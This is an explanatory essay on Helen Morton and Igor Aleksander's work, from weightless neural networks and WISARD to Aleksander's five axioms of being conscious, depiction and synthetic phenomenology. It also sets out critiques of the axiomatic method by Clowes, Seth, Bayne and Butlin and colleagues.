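# Helen Morton and Igor Aleksander's Axiomatic Theory of Machine Consciousness

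## Helen Morton, Igor Aleksander and their books on neural networks, 1990 to 1993

Helen Morton and Igor Aleksander wrote three books and a series of papers together between 1990 and 2012, first on artificial neural networks and later on what a machine would need in order to be conscious. An artificial neural network is a collection of simple computing elements, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns from examples, so a programmer does not have to work out every step in advance. The later work belongs to a small field called machine consciousness. In *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, Aleksander and Morton (2009) gave the field two aims: to clarify what it is for an organism to be conscious, "whether it be human, animal or artefact", and to examine whether informational machines could be conscious and how that might benefit computing.

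Morton and Aleksander gave their fullest joint answer in the last of their three books, *Aristotle's Laptop* (2012). Gamez (2014), an earlier co-author of Aleksander's, read it as a hypothesis about conscious thinking that applies to both humans and machines. Before that book, Aleksander had broken "being conscious" into five first-person statements, called axioms, and published them without Morton, both with Barry Dunmall and in solo books. The two books that Morton and Aleksander wrote in the early 1990s are about engineering and cognition, but the later theory uses the unusual artificial neuron they describe and networks of such neurons with feedback.

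### The authors and WISARD

Aleksander was born in Zagreb in 1937, studied in Italy and South Africa, and took a doctorate at Queen Mary College, London. He held a post at the University of Kent, then a chair at Brunel University from 1974 and another at Imperial College London from 1984. According to the IT History Society's *Igor Aleksander*, he was Gabor Professor of Neural Systems Engineering at Imperial from 1988 until he retired in 2002, and kept working on machine consciousness afterwards.

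Much less is public about Morton than about Aleksander. The 2009 paper gives Morton's affiliation as Brunel University, while the publisher's notice for *Aristotle's Laptop* on the website Conscious Robots places both authors at Imperial College London. Neither source gives Morton's job title or discipline. The best guide to Morton's views is therefore the work published under both names, although the credit is inconsistent. Imperial's page for Aleksander lists two journal articles from 2007 and 2008 under both names, but *Aristotle's Laptop* under Aleksander's alone.

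The best-known machine from Aleksander's years at Brunel is WISARD, short for Wilkie, Stonham and Aleksander's Recognition Device. According to the Science Museum Group's *CRS WISARD and key*, Aleksander completed it in 1981 with John Stonham, Bruce Wilkie and Eric Conant, and it could recognise individual human faces. It weighed 302 kilograms and was used for more than 20 years, including for recognising banknotes. Aleksander, Thomas and Bowden reported in *WISARD* (1984) that the firm Computer Recognition Systems had already made it into an industrial product, so the 1986 commercial launch date that Morton, Aleksander and three others later gave looks too late.

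That later survey, *A brief introduction to Weightless Neural Systems* (2009), by Aleksander, De Gregorio and colleagues, explains how the machine works. The input image is a pattern of 0s and 1s. A fixed random wiring splits it into small groups of *n* bits, and each group serves as an address in its own small memory chip. During training, the machine writes a 1 at every address that the training images pick out. To score a new image, it reads each chip at the address the image gives and counts the 1s. An image from the training set gets the maximum score. An image that shares only some groups with the training set scores between zero and the maximum, which is why WISARD tolerates noise.

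The machine has one bank of chips for each class of image, say one for each person, and assigns an image to the class whose bank has the highest count. Its confidence is the gap between the two highest counts divided by the highest, so counts of 90 and 60 give a confidence of one third. The larger the groups, the more specialised the machine's responses and the less freely it generalises.

### *An Introduction to Neural Computing*

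Morton and Aleksander's first book together is a 255-page textbook, published by Chapman and Hall in 1990. It appeared a few years after research on neural networks had revived. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the perceptron, an early network with a single layer of trainable neurons, could not learn certain simple functions, and interest collapsed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described error propagation (now usually called "backpropagation"), which overcame this limitation by making it possible to train networks with hidden layers.

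The book follows that history. A *Books : reviews* page at the University of York lists its twelve chapter titles, which run from "The McCulloch and Pitts legacy" and "The hard learning problem" through "The Hopfield breakthrough" and "Error propagation" to applications in speech, language and vision. Two chapters, "The secrets of the WISARD" and "Logical memory neurons", are closer to Aleksander's own work.

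S. Parfitt, a research fellow at IBM's UK Scientific Centre, reviewed the book for specialists in artificial intelligence who knew logic and programming but not neural networks. In *Book reviews*, Parfitt wrote that these readers should feel at home with its treatment of firing patterns as truth tables. A truth table lists the output for every possible combination of inputs, so it records what a neuron does but not how. Two devices with the same table are interchangeable, whatever is inside them, so a memory chip can stand in for a neuron. Parfitt noted that Aleksander preferred to build networks out of memory chips.

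Parfitt found the book rigorous and nearly always clear, called it an ideal introduction for a sceptic, and thought the learning algorithms were precise enough for a novice to start building networks from them. An accompanying software package, Michael Reiss's Cortex, let readers run and alter networks like those in the book. Parfitt's minor complaints were that the Cortex manual was rather brief and that a newcomer would not find "back propagation" in the book's index.

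### The weightless neuron

In most artificial neural networks, each connection has a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and fires if the total is high enough. The network learns by adjusting the weights. Weightless neurons have no weights on their connections. The Imperial College thesis *An analysis of learning in weightless neural systems* describes such systems as keeping everything they can modify in the nodes.

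A weightless neuron contains a lookup table with one row for each possible pattern of inputs. Aleksander and Morton describe a version in which each row can hold 0, 1 or *u*, for "undefined". When the current input selects a row holding *u*, the neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random. Before training, every row holds *u*. During training, a separate teaching line supplies the desired output, and the neuron stores that value in the row for the current input. If a later example contradicts the stored value, the row goes back to *u*.

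Training fills only the rows for the taught patterns. To respond sensibly to other patterns, the neuron needs a rule for filling the remaining rows. The rule uses Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. An untaught pattern takes the output of the nearest taught pattern. If two taught patterns with opposite outputs tie for nearest, the row stays at *u*.

The table below lists all eight rows for a neuron with three inputs and gives its outputs after two different courses of training, each with two examples.

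| Input | Taught 111→1 and 000→0 | Taught 111→1 and 100→0 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 (taught) | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | *u* |
| 010 | 0 | *u* |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 (taught) |
| 101 | 1 | *u* |
| 110 | 1 | *u* |
| 111 | 1 (taught) | 1 (taught) |

In the first case, the neuron outputs 1 for the input 110, because 110 differs from 111 in one position and from 000 in two. The two examples have in effect taught it to take a majority vote. In the second case, 110 differs from 111 and from 100 in one position each, so there is a tie and the output is random. The two taught patterns share their first digit, so only the other two digits affect the output, and when those disagree the output is random.

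One advantage of the design is that training can be a single write to memory. In their handbook chapter *Weightless memory based networks*, Aleksander and Morton list this one-shot learning among its key features, along with how easily ordinary digital hardware can implement it. A single weightless neuron can also compute functions that a single weighted neuron cannot. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. No choice of weights produces this function, but a lookup table can store its four rows.

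However, a neuron that can store a function can't always generalise to it. The Hamming rule assumes that similar inputs should have similar outputs. This is usually reasonable for pictures, but it fails for exclusive-or, where changing any one input flips the correct output. A neuron taught three of the four rows of the truth table can't infer the fourth, because that row's nearest neighbours all have the opposite output.

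The other drawback is the table's size. A table for *n* inputs has 2ⁿ rows, so three inputs need 8 rows and twenty need over a million. Each neuron in the 144 × 144 network that the pair described in 2009 has 288 inputs, and no memory could hold a table that large. A simulation can avoid storing the table by keeping only the taught examples and computing distances from them when a new pattern arrives.

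### Feedback, attractors and iconic learning

WISARD had no internal representation of what it had learned, which Aleksander came to think essential. In an interview for The Independent's *Network*, he explained that an operator could show WISARD a face, type in the name Fred, and later get "Fred" back when the face reappeared, but could not get the face back from the name. His remedy was to connect the neurons to one another, so that each takes some of its inputs from the others' outputs.

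With that change the network becomes a neural state machine. Its firing pattern at any moment is its state, and its next state *s*′ depends on its present state *s* and the input from outside *x*, so *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *x*). The lookup tables of all the neurons together form the function *f*. The states the network has learned, and the transitions between them, make up its state structure.

Three neurons are enough to show what feedback does. Each neuron takes the outputs of all three as its inputs, and nothing comes in from outside. The network is taught to stay in state 111 when it is in 111 and in 000 when it is in 000, which gives every neuron the majority-vote table from the first column above. If the network starts in 110, all three neurons output 1, so it moves to 111 and stays there. If it starts in 100, it goes to 000 instead. States like 111 and 000, which the network enters from nearby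 states and then keeps, are attractors. They work as memories that the network can recall from a damaged version.

The random value *u* also keeps the network from getting stuck in a state where its training doesn't determine the output. Suppose that two neurons, each reading both outputs, have learned to hold the states 11 and 00. The state 10 is equally far from both, so each neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random. At each step, the network has an even chance of landing on one of the two learned states, where it stops.

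Morton and Aleksander studied networks of this kind under the name "general neural unit". *General neural unit* (Aleksander and Morton, 1991) showed that such a network could retrieve learned images at its internal connections from distorted versions of them. They also calculated how much feedback gives the best retrieval and confirmed the predictions by experiment. An optimum makes sense because with too little feedback the state follows the distorted input, and with too much the network settles into one of its memories largely regardless of the input.

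Training still has to determine which firing pattern goes with which input. An engineer could assign arbitrary codes, such as state 0110 for Fred's face and 1001 for a teacup. The state machine would work, but no one could learn anything about the face from its code. Iconic learning, which the pair also call iconic transfer, instead uses the input pattern itself, or a sample of it, as the state. Each neuron has a teaching line, which the experimenter connects to a point of the input picture. In one training step, every neuron learns to output the value of its own point. Together these outputs form the network's state, which is therefore a sample of the picture.

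Feedback then lets the network keep a learned picture when the input changes to something unknown. Aleksander (2009) notes this in *Designing Conscious Systems*, a paper he wrote without Morton, and treats it as the basis of the network's memory of experience. The picture persists because of the Hamming rule. An unfamiliar input is roughly as far from one stored example as from another, so it hardly affects which one is nearest. The half of each neuron's inputs that comes from the network's own state determines which one is nearest, and that half still matches the learned picture. If the experimenter trains the network on a series of pictures, each state can lead to the next, and the network can replay the series from its first picture.

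An experimenter can display such a state on a screen and see Fred's face. Iconic training, however extensive, does not settle the harder question of whether the state is also a picture for the network.

### *Neurons and Symbols*

The second book, *Neurons and Symbols: The Stuff That Mind Is Made Of* (1993), applied this machinery to a dispute in cognitive science. Symbolists held that explaining thinking means finding the program-like rules by which the mind manipulates symbols, while connectionists held that one has to know what the brain's networks are doing. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, the book offers a compromise between the two views, based on Morton and Aleksander's own research and explained from first principles without much mathematics.

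The compromise is automata theory, the branch of computer science that describes machines only by their states, their inputs and the rules for moving from one state to the next. A running program's state is the content of its memory plus its place in the instructions, and the state of a neural network with feedback is its firing pattern. Morton and Aleksander argued that one theory can therefore describe both kinds of system, and used it to re-examine the history of artificial intelligence, including language, problem solving and vision. They proposed the neural state machine model, in which they represented goals, states and actions within a network, and they considered what happens to such a network when parts of it are damaged.

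In a review also published under the heading *Book reviews*, Jonathan Farrington of University College London welcomed the book as timely, because symbolic methods had a great deal of theory behind them and connectionism had little. Farrington praised its clear account of attractors and its absorbing summary of the debate of the mid-1980s, and judged the theory computationally and mathematically sound, though the harder examples call for patience.

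Farrington also questioned what the unification amounts to. A reader comes away thinking of every process as an automaton, but wonders whether these automata are symbolic, neural or an abstraction from both, and whether the whole view is reductionist. The doubt is fair, because any digital device with a finite memory is a finite automaton, so the theory should be expected to cover both camps. The common description lets them compare their models, but it gives neither an advantage.

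Learning could favour neurons, because a network acquires its state structure from experience, while a programmer usually has to write a symbolic system's rules by hand. Morton and Aleksander returned to this point repeatedly, and it drew the one sharp complaint in Farrington's review. Farrington allowed that their criticism of symbolic learning might well be justified, but objected that they gave no counter-argument, such as Allen Newell's later work on Soar. Soar is a symbolic system that learns. When it gets stuck on a problem and then solves it, it stores the solution as a new rule. Soar may learn less flexibly than a network, but Morton and Aleksander needed to argue that, because their case for neurons relied heavily on the weakness of symbolic learning.

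## The five axioms of being conscious, 1996 to 2007

Iconic learning let Aleksander put pictures of the world inside a network. In the mid-1990s he asked what else a network would need to be conscious. His first answer, in the solo book *Impossible Minds* (1996), was one postulate and eleven corollaries. *Neuroconsciousness* (1996), a journal article on the same approach, has twelve corollaries. Its postulate is that a conscious object must be neural, and that the firing of some of its neurons is responsible for its conscious states. The list of corollaries has no fixed end, on the view that a definition of consciousness is an open-ended series of properties.

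By 2001 Aleksander had replaced this scheme with five axioms. In *Models Consciousness*, a set of tutorial slides, Aleksander (2004) recalled introducing them at a meeting in Skövde, Sweden, and publishing them in 2003 with Barry Dunmall, who designed the software for the group's brain models. Aleksander had started in 1996 from a postulate about neurons, but the axioms start from first-person descriptions of what being conscious is like and only then turn to neurons as a way of meeting them.

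Aleksander developed the list of axioms alone in *The World in My Mind, My Mind in the World* (2005). Morton co-wrote two papers with him in 2007. "Why Axiomatic Models of Being Conscious?" revisits the mechanism for each axiom and how the five interact. "Axiomatic Consciousness Theory For Visual Phenomenology In Artificial Intelligence" applies the scheme to vision.

| Label in 2004 | Statement in 2004 | Other labels |
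|---|---|---|
| Perception | "I am in the middle of an 'out there' world" | Presence, depiction |
| Imagination | "I can recall 'out there' worlds and imagine worlds" | None |
| Attention | "I am only conscious of that to which I attend" | None |
| Planning | "I imagine doing future things" | Volition |
| Emotion | "My emotions affect and are affected by my decisions" | Emotion-based volition |

The variations in wording also change the meaning. By 2009 the emotion axiom had become an ability to evaluate the results of different plans in the light of experience. *Neural Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2008) combines emotion and volition, and Aleksander's list in Robohub's *Machine consciousness* (2014) ends with the capacity to decide what to do and omits emotion. The 2004 wording describes something a person feels, whereas a chess program can also evaluate plans. The ability described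 in the later wording is easier to build but less obviously about being conscious.

### Mechanisms for the last four axioms

In Aleksander's mechanism for presence, called depiction, the network combines sensory signals with signals about the body's movements so that its state represents a world "out there". The mechanisms for imagination, attention, planning and emotion all operate on these depictive states.

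Imagination requires those states to occur when nothing being sensed matches them. The proposed mechanism is re-entry, the same feedback that lets a network hold a learned picture or replay a series of pictures.

Aleksander and Morton worked out a version for a viewer that turns its head. The memory stores pairs (E, A), where E is a view and A is the head movement that goes with it. When the memory is in the state (Eₖ, Aₖ) and a new pair (Eⱼ, Aⱼ) arrives, the network learns to take the new pair as its next state:

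((Eⱼ, Aⱼ), (Eₖ, Aₖ)) → (Eⱼ, Aⱼ)

When the viewer stops moving, the input still contains the view Eⱼ but no movement, so it may be equally close to several stored pairs that combine this view with different movements. The network picks one at random. Each of those movements once led to another view, so the memory goes on to scenes that the viewer would see by turning its head. With the eyes closed, neither half of the input is meaningful, and the memory can move freely through everything it has learned.

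Aleksander and Morton tried this out on a toy world, a row of letters that the network saw through a window three letters wide. During training, the window slid from the centre to each end and back. After training, the network started from random noise, settled on a real three-letter view, and began to move along the row in imagination. When it imagined an impossible move, such as going left from the leftmost position, it stayed where it was.

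The network recalled a space it had already explored, but the axiom also covers worlds that a person has never experienced. In 2009, Aleksander suggested that these could come from random transitions between states or from language, as when someone learns that igloos are made of ice bricks. Random transitions would mostly put old scenes in a new order. Language looks more promising, but it needs a network that can turn a sentence into a picture, and in 2004 Aleksander still listed natural language under "What next?".

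Aleksander's model uses movement signals to select what it attends to. It imitates the superior colliculus, a brain structure that moves the eye so that the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the sharpest vision, lands on fine detail or on something that is changing. When attention turns inward, internally generated motor signals select part of an imagined scene in the same way. This explains how one thing is selected over another, but it does not account for the word "only" in the axiom, because steering an eye does not by itself make the selected content conscious and leave the rest unconscious.

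Planning relies on chains of learned states. A need such as hunger makes the memory run through the chains that lead to food. In their 2009 paper, Aleksander and Morton described a network that modelled Betty, a tool-making crow at Oxford University. When shown a food canister in a jar and a bendable rod, the network ran through a series of pictures in which the crow makes the tool. It ran through a different series, in which the crow does nothing, when shown an empty jar. But the experimenters had trained the network on a successful attempt, so it was recalling a solution rather than comparing possible ones.

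The emotion mechanism compares imagined outcomes, scoring each by the rewards and discouragements that past outcomes brought. Aleksander (2007), in *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines*, gave the example of choosing a meal in a restaurant. The diner imagines the dishes on offer. Liking for some of them and fear of putting on weight are separate emotional states that run in parallel in the neural network. Together they shape the "volitional" state, which is what the diner wants.

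Liking and fear can conflict. Aleksander proposed in 2009 that the system sometimes resolves such conflicts arbitrarily, and that this can give the organism "a certain feeling of freedom". An arbitrary choice would be unpredictable, perhaps even to the one who makes it, but the mechanism does not explain why it should feel like anything.

Planning and emotion have much less experimental support than the first three axioms. In 2004 Aleksander listed six projects from the previous six years, including models of face recognition, a mobile robot and the visual deficits in Parkinson's disease. None covered emotion, and he counted the robot, which finds a target colour and moves to it, as covering only half of the planning axiom. Aleksander, Mercedes Lahnstein and Rabinder Lee published a paper on will and emotions in the 2005 proceedings of AISB, the British society for artificial intelligence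 and the simulation of behaviour. But Aleksander and Morton set both axioms aside in their 2007 paper on vision, and in 2009 Aleksander still described both as topics for current research. His later system VisAw, which looks at faces and imagines them, addresses only presence, imagination and attention.

### The kernel architecture

Aleksander connected the five mechanisms in what he called the kernel architecture, because separately they would not form a single conscious system. *Progress in machine consciousness* (Gamez, 2008) describes the architecture's four modules. The perceptual module depicts what the senses pick up. The memory module recalls experience and runs through possible plans, the emotion module evaluates those "thoughts", and the action module initiates the best plan.

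In the restaurant example, the perceptual module would depict the menu and the table. The memory module would simulate eating the lasagne and eating the salad, the emotion module would score both, and the action module would place the order. Attention depends on a link from the action module back to the perceptual module, rather than on a module of its own. Signals about eye movements pass through this link and determine which neurons the current glimpse affects. Aleksander and Morton therefore presented the kernel as distributing the axioms across four neural areas, without a one-to-one match between axioms and modules.

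Aleksander treated the self as a corollary of the axioms, not as a separate module. On his account, a system that combines sensory, imagined, attentional and emotional depictions will produce descriptions that begin with the word "I". This plausibly explains why such a system would talk about itself, but it is disputed whether the word would refer to anyone.

Aleksander built several brain-inspired versions of the kernel with Dunmall's software, the Neural Representation Modeller. Gamez called them minimal implementations of the five axioms, which under Aleksander's theory gives them the potential for phenomenal consciousness, or actual experience. "Minimal" is used broadly here, since by Aleksander's own account the work on volition and emotion was unfinished.

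### The case for starting from introspection

Psychologists have long distrusted introspection as evidence because no one else can check it. Aleksander acknowledged this but thought introspection acceptable for developing designs. An engineer needs a specification before building anything, and first-person statements can supply one. The next step is to ask what a mechanism would have to do for a system to have, for itself, the sensation each statement describes. The last step is to make the mechanisms work together.

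This approach also replaces the question the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked in 1974, what it is like to be a bat, with one that an engineer can at least propose answers to. Aleksander accepted that no one can answer Nagel's question from outside, and asked instead what a bat's brain must do for the bat to know what it is like to be a bat. He wrote in *Times Higher Education* that he found living brains too complicated to start with. He argued that if consciousness is a property of neural material, a general theory will be easier to develop by building and analysing an artificial version first.

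In their 2007 paper on vision, Aleksander and Morton revised an earlier description of experience by considering the mechanism behind it, which is how the exchange between introspection and engineering should work. Aleksander and Dunmall had argued in 2003 that the world is made up of minimal events, the smallest things a person could be conscious of. Aleksander and Morton wrote that this was wrong, and that the fine grain people experience comes from the perceiving machinery. In a brain, the size of the neurons determines that grain. They concluded that an artificial system also needs a fine-grained network of cells, because the pixels of a stored image take no part in the dynamic process that the axioms require.

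The method cannot establish that a machine is conscious, even if the machine has all five mechanisms. Aleksander acknowledged this in 2004, writing that the five axioms seem to be a necessary set but that a sufficient set may be very large and "investigator dependent". If so, a machine that lacks one of the five, such as imagination, can be ruled out, but a machine that has them all may still lack something nobody has listed. Aleksander accordingly wrote in 2009 that there is no licence for calling a non-living system conscious, and that it is wrong to pretend such a machine is conscious in the way a living organism is.

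Introspection alone cannot establish even that the axioms are necessary for consciousness. Adults who look inward find imagination, planning and emotion alongside being conscious, but it doesn't follow that nothing could be conscious without them. A newborn baby may feel pain without planning anything. If so, planning is part of a rich adult form of consciousness but isn't required for being conscious at all.

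Other researchers have nonetheless found the list useful. According to Aleksander, the roboticist Owen Holland suggested testing his robot Cronos against the five axioms. In a doctoral thesis, Gamez (2008) applied Aleksander's theory, along with those of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, to a simulated network that controlled a virtual robot's eye movements. Using all three theories was sensible, since none of them is known to be sufficient.

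### Objections to the axiomatic method

In *Axioms, properties and criteria*, Clowes and Seth objected to the goal of using axioms to build a conscious artefact. They distinguished a strong approach, which tries to produce consciousness itself, from a weak one, which simulates its key mechanisms. Gamez's comparison with gold illustrates the difference, since a computer can model the price of gold without containing any. The strong approach presupposes a mature theory, which the weak approach can help to develop. Clowes and Seth argued that artificial consciousness should take the weak approach.

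Aleksander's statements contain most of a reply to Clowes and Seth, though he did not write them as one. In *Times Higher Education* he defended "artificial consciousness" as an explanatory metaphor and conceded that the artificial and the real are not equal in every respect. The Parkinson's model and the 2007 correction are also what the weak approach should produce. But Aleksander also presented the axioms as suggesting what an object needs to be conscious, and on that reading the objection holds, because there is no mature theory to build from without a sufficient set of axioms.

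A second objection concerns the word "axiom". Bayne (2018), in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, examined Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with integrated information and also starts from five axioms. He required an axiom to be self-evidently true of every possible conscious being, including infants and machines, and to impose a real constraint on theories. He concluded that each of IIT's axioms fails one condition or the other. For example, the axiom that consciousness exists may be self-evident, but it barely constrains theories of consciousness because hardly any of them deny it.

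Bayne did not discuss Aleksander's list, so applying his argument to it is an inference. Most of the five axioms would pass the second condition and fail the first. The planning and emotion axioms exclude many systems, but neither is self-evidently true of a newborn. The attention axiom makes a strong claim about the relationship between attention and consciousness, which Bayne thinks researchers should investigate. Presence is perhaps the safest axiom, though some deep meditative states might be exceptions.

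The best reply, again a reconstruction, is that the two theories use the word "axiom" differently. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, a central statement of IIT, axioms are truths that no one can doubt and that need no proof. Aleksander and Dunmall explicitly did not claim to offer a rigorous deductive system, and Gamez noted that Aleksander treats the list as preliminary and open to revision. Bayne considered a "merely heuristic" reading, on which axioms suggest hypotheses without supporting them. He found it implausible for IIT, but it suits Aleksander's axioms well.

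That reply defends the axioms as a design method, but if they only suggest what to build, a machine's satisfying them is no reason to think it conscious. In 2014 Aleksander called them "commonly felt and largely agreed-on", but agreement among adult humans is not evidence about other kinds of mind. The axioms could still be useful under Bayne's alternative. He proposed treating consciousness as a natural kind, like hepatitis. Doctors began with symptoms that tended to occur together, then found the viruses responsible and could test for those. Imagination, attention and the rest could be among the symptoms from which a similar search for consciousness begins.

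The newest alternative, proposed by Butlin, Long and colleagues in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is to assess AI systems against the best-supported neuroscientific theories of consciousness. Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here’s How We Can Tell* reported that they drew a list of indicators from six theories, assuming that consciousness depends on computation and not on biological material. One was global workspace theory, in which specialised processes share information through a common system. Butlin and many of the same colleagues developed the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), where the indicators inform a credence, or degree of confidence, that a given system is conscious, and no single indicator is decisive.

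Bernard Baars, who devised global workspace theory, and Stan Franklin argued that Franklin's job-placement program for US Navy sailors was conscious because it had the cognitive processes that humans need for consciousness. In 2014, Aleksander doubted that having such processes amounts to experiencing consciousness as humans do. The same doubt applies to any list of functional indicators and to his own mechanisms.

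A defender of the axioms could add that scientific theories also depend on introspection, because experiments on human consciousness usually rely on what people report. The theories also disagree. Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the 2023 co-authors, points out in the draft *AI and Consciousness* that IIT implies some current AI systems are already slightly conscious, so the choice of theories affects the verdict. Butlin and colleagues therefore have no neutral starting point either. Their method still has the advantage, because experimenters can compare many people's reports with measurements of their brains, and credences can reflect disagreement between theories. Aleksander's list began with one person's introspection and includes no rule for what to conclude when a machine meets three of the five axioms.

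## Depiction and synthetic phenomenology, 2000 to 2009

Depiction, the mechanism for the first axiom, underlies the other four. Someone looking around a room sees a stable room with themselves in the middle of it, but the fovea takes in only one small patch at a time, and the patch changes with every eye movement. A camera that recorded the patches in order would produce a series of small pictures with no record of where each belongs.

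A depiction adds the missing information by combining sensory signals with signals about the body's movements. Aleksander and Dunmall published the idea in 2000, a year before the axioms. In his 2004 slides, Aleksander described it as the "locking" of "what" signals from the eye to "where" signals from the muscles. Morton co-wrote the 2007 and 2009 papers that developed it.

### Muscular indexing

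Aleksander and Morton explained the mechanism in 2009 with the example of a face. The eye starts on the nose, at coordinates (0,0), and iconic learning copies the image of the nose into an area of the network with the same index. The gaze then shifts slightly to the ear, at (1,0). The signals that move the eye select a different area, centred on (1,0), and the network stores the ear there. If it always stored the fovea's image in the same neurons, the ear would replace the nose, because each falls on the same part of the retina when the eye looks at it. After both steps, the inner state contains the nose and ear in their correct relative positions, although the eye never sees both sharply at once.

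Muscular indexing also keeps the inner picture still as the gaze moves. If the eye returns to the nose, the nose goes back to area (0,0). Aleksander and Morton consider this stability central to presence. The network must compensate for the organism's own movements so that its state represents a world those movements leave unchanged.

Iconic learning alone can't do this, even though its results look like pictures. An experimenter sees a face on the screen because the display puts each neuron's output at the point of the picture that the neuron learned. If someone shuffled the display, the face would turn into noise, but the network would work as before, since each neuron takes its inputs from random places. The network can use an index, however, because the position of the ear's area corresponds to the eye movement that will bring the ear back into view.

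Some evidence suggests that brains do something similar. Gamez (2008), in *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, describes cells that Galletti and Battaglini found in monkeys in 1989. Each cell responds to a small visual stimulus only when the monkey's eyes point in a particular direction. If the gaze moves, other cells respond to the same stimulus. Aleksander cited thirteen papers of this kind, including some on neurons whose responses depend on the position of the head, the movement of an arm or the distance of the object.

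These recordings show that brains combine vision with posture, but not that the combination produces a feeling of presence. A brain needs the same information to guide a hand towards a cup, and it might do that without any experience. The theory predicts that people with no link between motor information and sensory input can't form depictions. Gamez suggested that lesions in a monkey might provide a more direct test, but a monkey can't describe how the world seems to it.

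Aleksander considers vision the most depictive sense, followed by touch and then hearing, and thinks smell and taste hardly depict at all. He expects imagination to become less vivid in the same order, which fits the common experience that a face is easier to imagine than a smell. Aleksander and Dunmall also used muscular position to explain how the senses combine. They argued that the sight and feel of a cup seem to belong to one object because the brain associates both with the same location.

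### From a glimpse to a whole space

Eye movements reveal only part of what people feel around them. In their 2007 paper on vision, Aleksander and Morton distinguished four levels of visual sensation by the movement each requires.

| Level | Movement required | How the network represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Foveal view | None | The current glimpse |
| Eyefield sensation | Eyes | One state of the perceptual module, made of glimpses indexed by eye position |
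| Frontal sensation | Head and torso | Many eyefield states in the memory module, linked by head movements |
| Space sensation | Whole body | Several frontal structures, linked by the movements that lead from one to another |

Earlier work had assumed that indexing would also handle head movements. Aleksander and Morton now doubted this, because giving every view its own patch of neurons would be wasteful, even with as much tissue as a brain has. A vast internal panorama would also have no clear point of view, whereas people feel they are at the centre of a space. Beyond the eyefield, the model therefore represents places as successive states of the same neurons, and movements as transitions between those states.

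Suppose an organism looks around while facing north and then turns to face south. Each direction gives it a group of linked views, and turning its body links the two groups. When it faces north again, its memory module can run through the southern views while its perceptual module depicts the northern one, so the organism imagines what is behind it while seeing what is in front.

The evidence for this scheme is thin. The row-of-letters simulation in the same paper tested only the frontal level and had no perceptual module. Aleksander and Morton forced three-letter views onto the input as if such a module had supplied them, so the simulation did not use muscular indexing. They acknowledged that, apart from this "toy simulation", the paper was purely a feasibility study.

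### Betty the crow

The network that modelled Betty, the Oxford crow, shows how much iconic learning can do without indexing. Aleksander and Morton used 20,736 neurons, one for each point of a 144 × 144 picture. Each neuron has 288 inputs, half drawn at random from the input picture and half from the network's own state. A caption in Aleksander's solo paper of the same year gives 72 inputs of each kind and "2076" neurons. The main text of that paper matches the joint paper, and the neuron count in the caption looks like a misprint.

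Iconic learning turned each training picture into a state that led to the next through feedback, so a picture of the jar and rod was enough to start the tool-making series. Aleksander and Morton interpret this replay as imagining a future action. Carrying out the action empties the jar, and the picture of the empty jar then starts the series in which the crow does nothing.

Aleksander and Morton call this behaviour only "quasi-phenomenal". They define a phenomenal state as one that represents reality directly, as a decent approximation of it, and from the organism's own point of view. The network's pictures show the crow as a spectator would see it. Betty would have seen the rod and the jar, but not a crow bending a rod. Iconic learning makes the network's state resemble its input, regardless of whose view the input shows. Moving the camera to the crow's eye would give the right viewpoint,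 but the network would still need muscular indexing to combine successive glimpses.

### Synthetic phenomenology

Phenomenology is the study of experience from the first-person point of view, a tradition that began with the philosopher Edmund Husserl. *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology* (Calì, 2022) traces the term "synthetic phenomenology" to J. Scott Jordan, who introduced it by analogy with synthetic biology at a 1998 workshop in Munich.

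Researchers have used the term "synthetic phenomenology" in more than one way. For Chrisley and Parthemore, in *Synthetic Phenomenology* (2007), it means using an artificial agent to specify what an experience contains, since words cannot always do so. The agent need not have any experiences itself. Morton and Aleksander apply the term to the machine. In their 2007 chapter "Depictive Architectures for Synthetic Phenomenology", which Gamez quotes, a system S is synthetically phenomenological only if some mechanism inside it represents how S and its surroundings "seem" from S's own point of view. They then define a depiction as a state of S that represents the world "from a virtual point of view within S", as accurately as S's purposes require. They assert that depiction is the mechanism a system needs to meet the first definition.

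The first definition includes the word "seem", but the second requires only a sufficiently accurate representation from a viewpoint. A robot vacuum cleaner can meet that requirement. It builds a map of a room from its sensors and its own movements, tracks its position on the map and steers accordingly. Few people would conclude that the room seems like anything to the robot. The definition bases the standard of accuracy on the system's purposes, and a coarse map is accurate enough for cleaning a floor. This weakens one reply Aleksander and Morton could make, that the map is too coarse because they want a fine-grained neural state that resembles the scene.

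*Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008), a review by nine researchers, states the chapter's requirements as two conditions. It must be possible to ascribe a first-person view to the model, and the model must be able to explain how it represents "the way things seem" in a form it can use for action. The vacuum cleaner's map is usable for action, so the second condition excludes it only if "seem" means more than representation from a viewpoint.

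### The comparison with the global workspace

The chapter applied these tests to Aleksander's kernel architecture and to Murray Shanahan's model of Baars's global workspace. In Baars's theory, many unconscious processes, such as various kinds of memory, compete to enter the workspace. The process most relevant to current sensory input wins, and the workspace broadcasts that process's content to all the others, which changes their states. Each broadcast is a moment of consciousness, and successive broadcasts form the stream of consciousness. Shanahan built his version from weightless neurons and put visual data directly into the competing processes. Aleksander and Morton later described this as a move towards phenomenology.

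According to Gamez, the chapter concluded that the kernel architecture is synthetically phenomenological and that the global workspace is not. One argument for the distinction is that broadcasting alone does not supply a point of view, since a workspace could broadcast a number or a sentence as easily as a scene. But the comparison favored the kernel architecture, which consists of modules that work on depictions, because the chapter had already asserted that a system needs depiction to be synthetically phenomenological.

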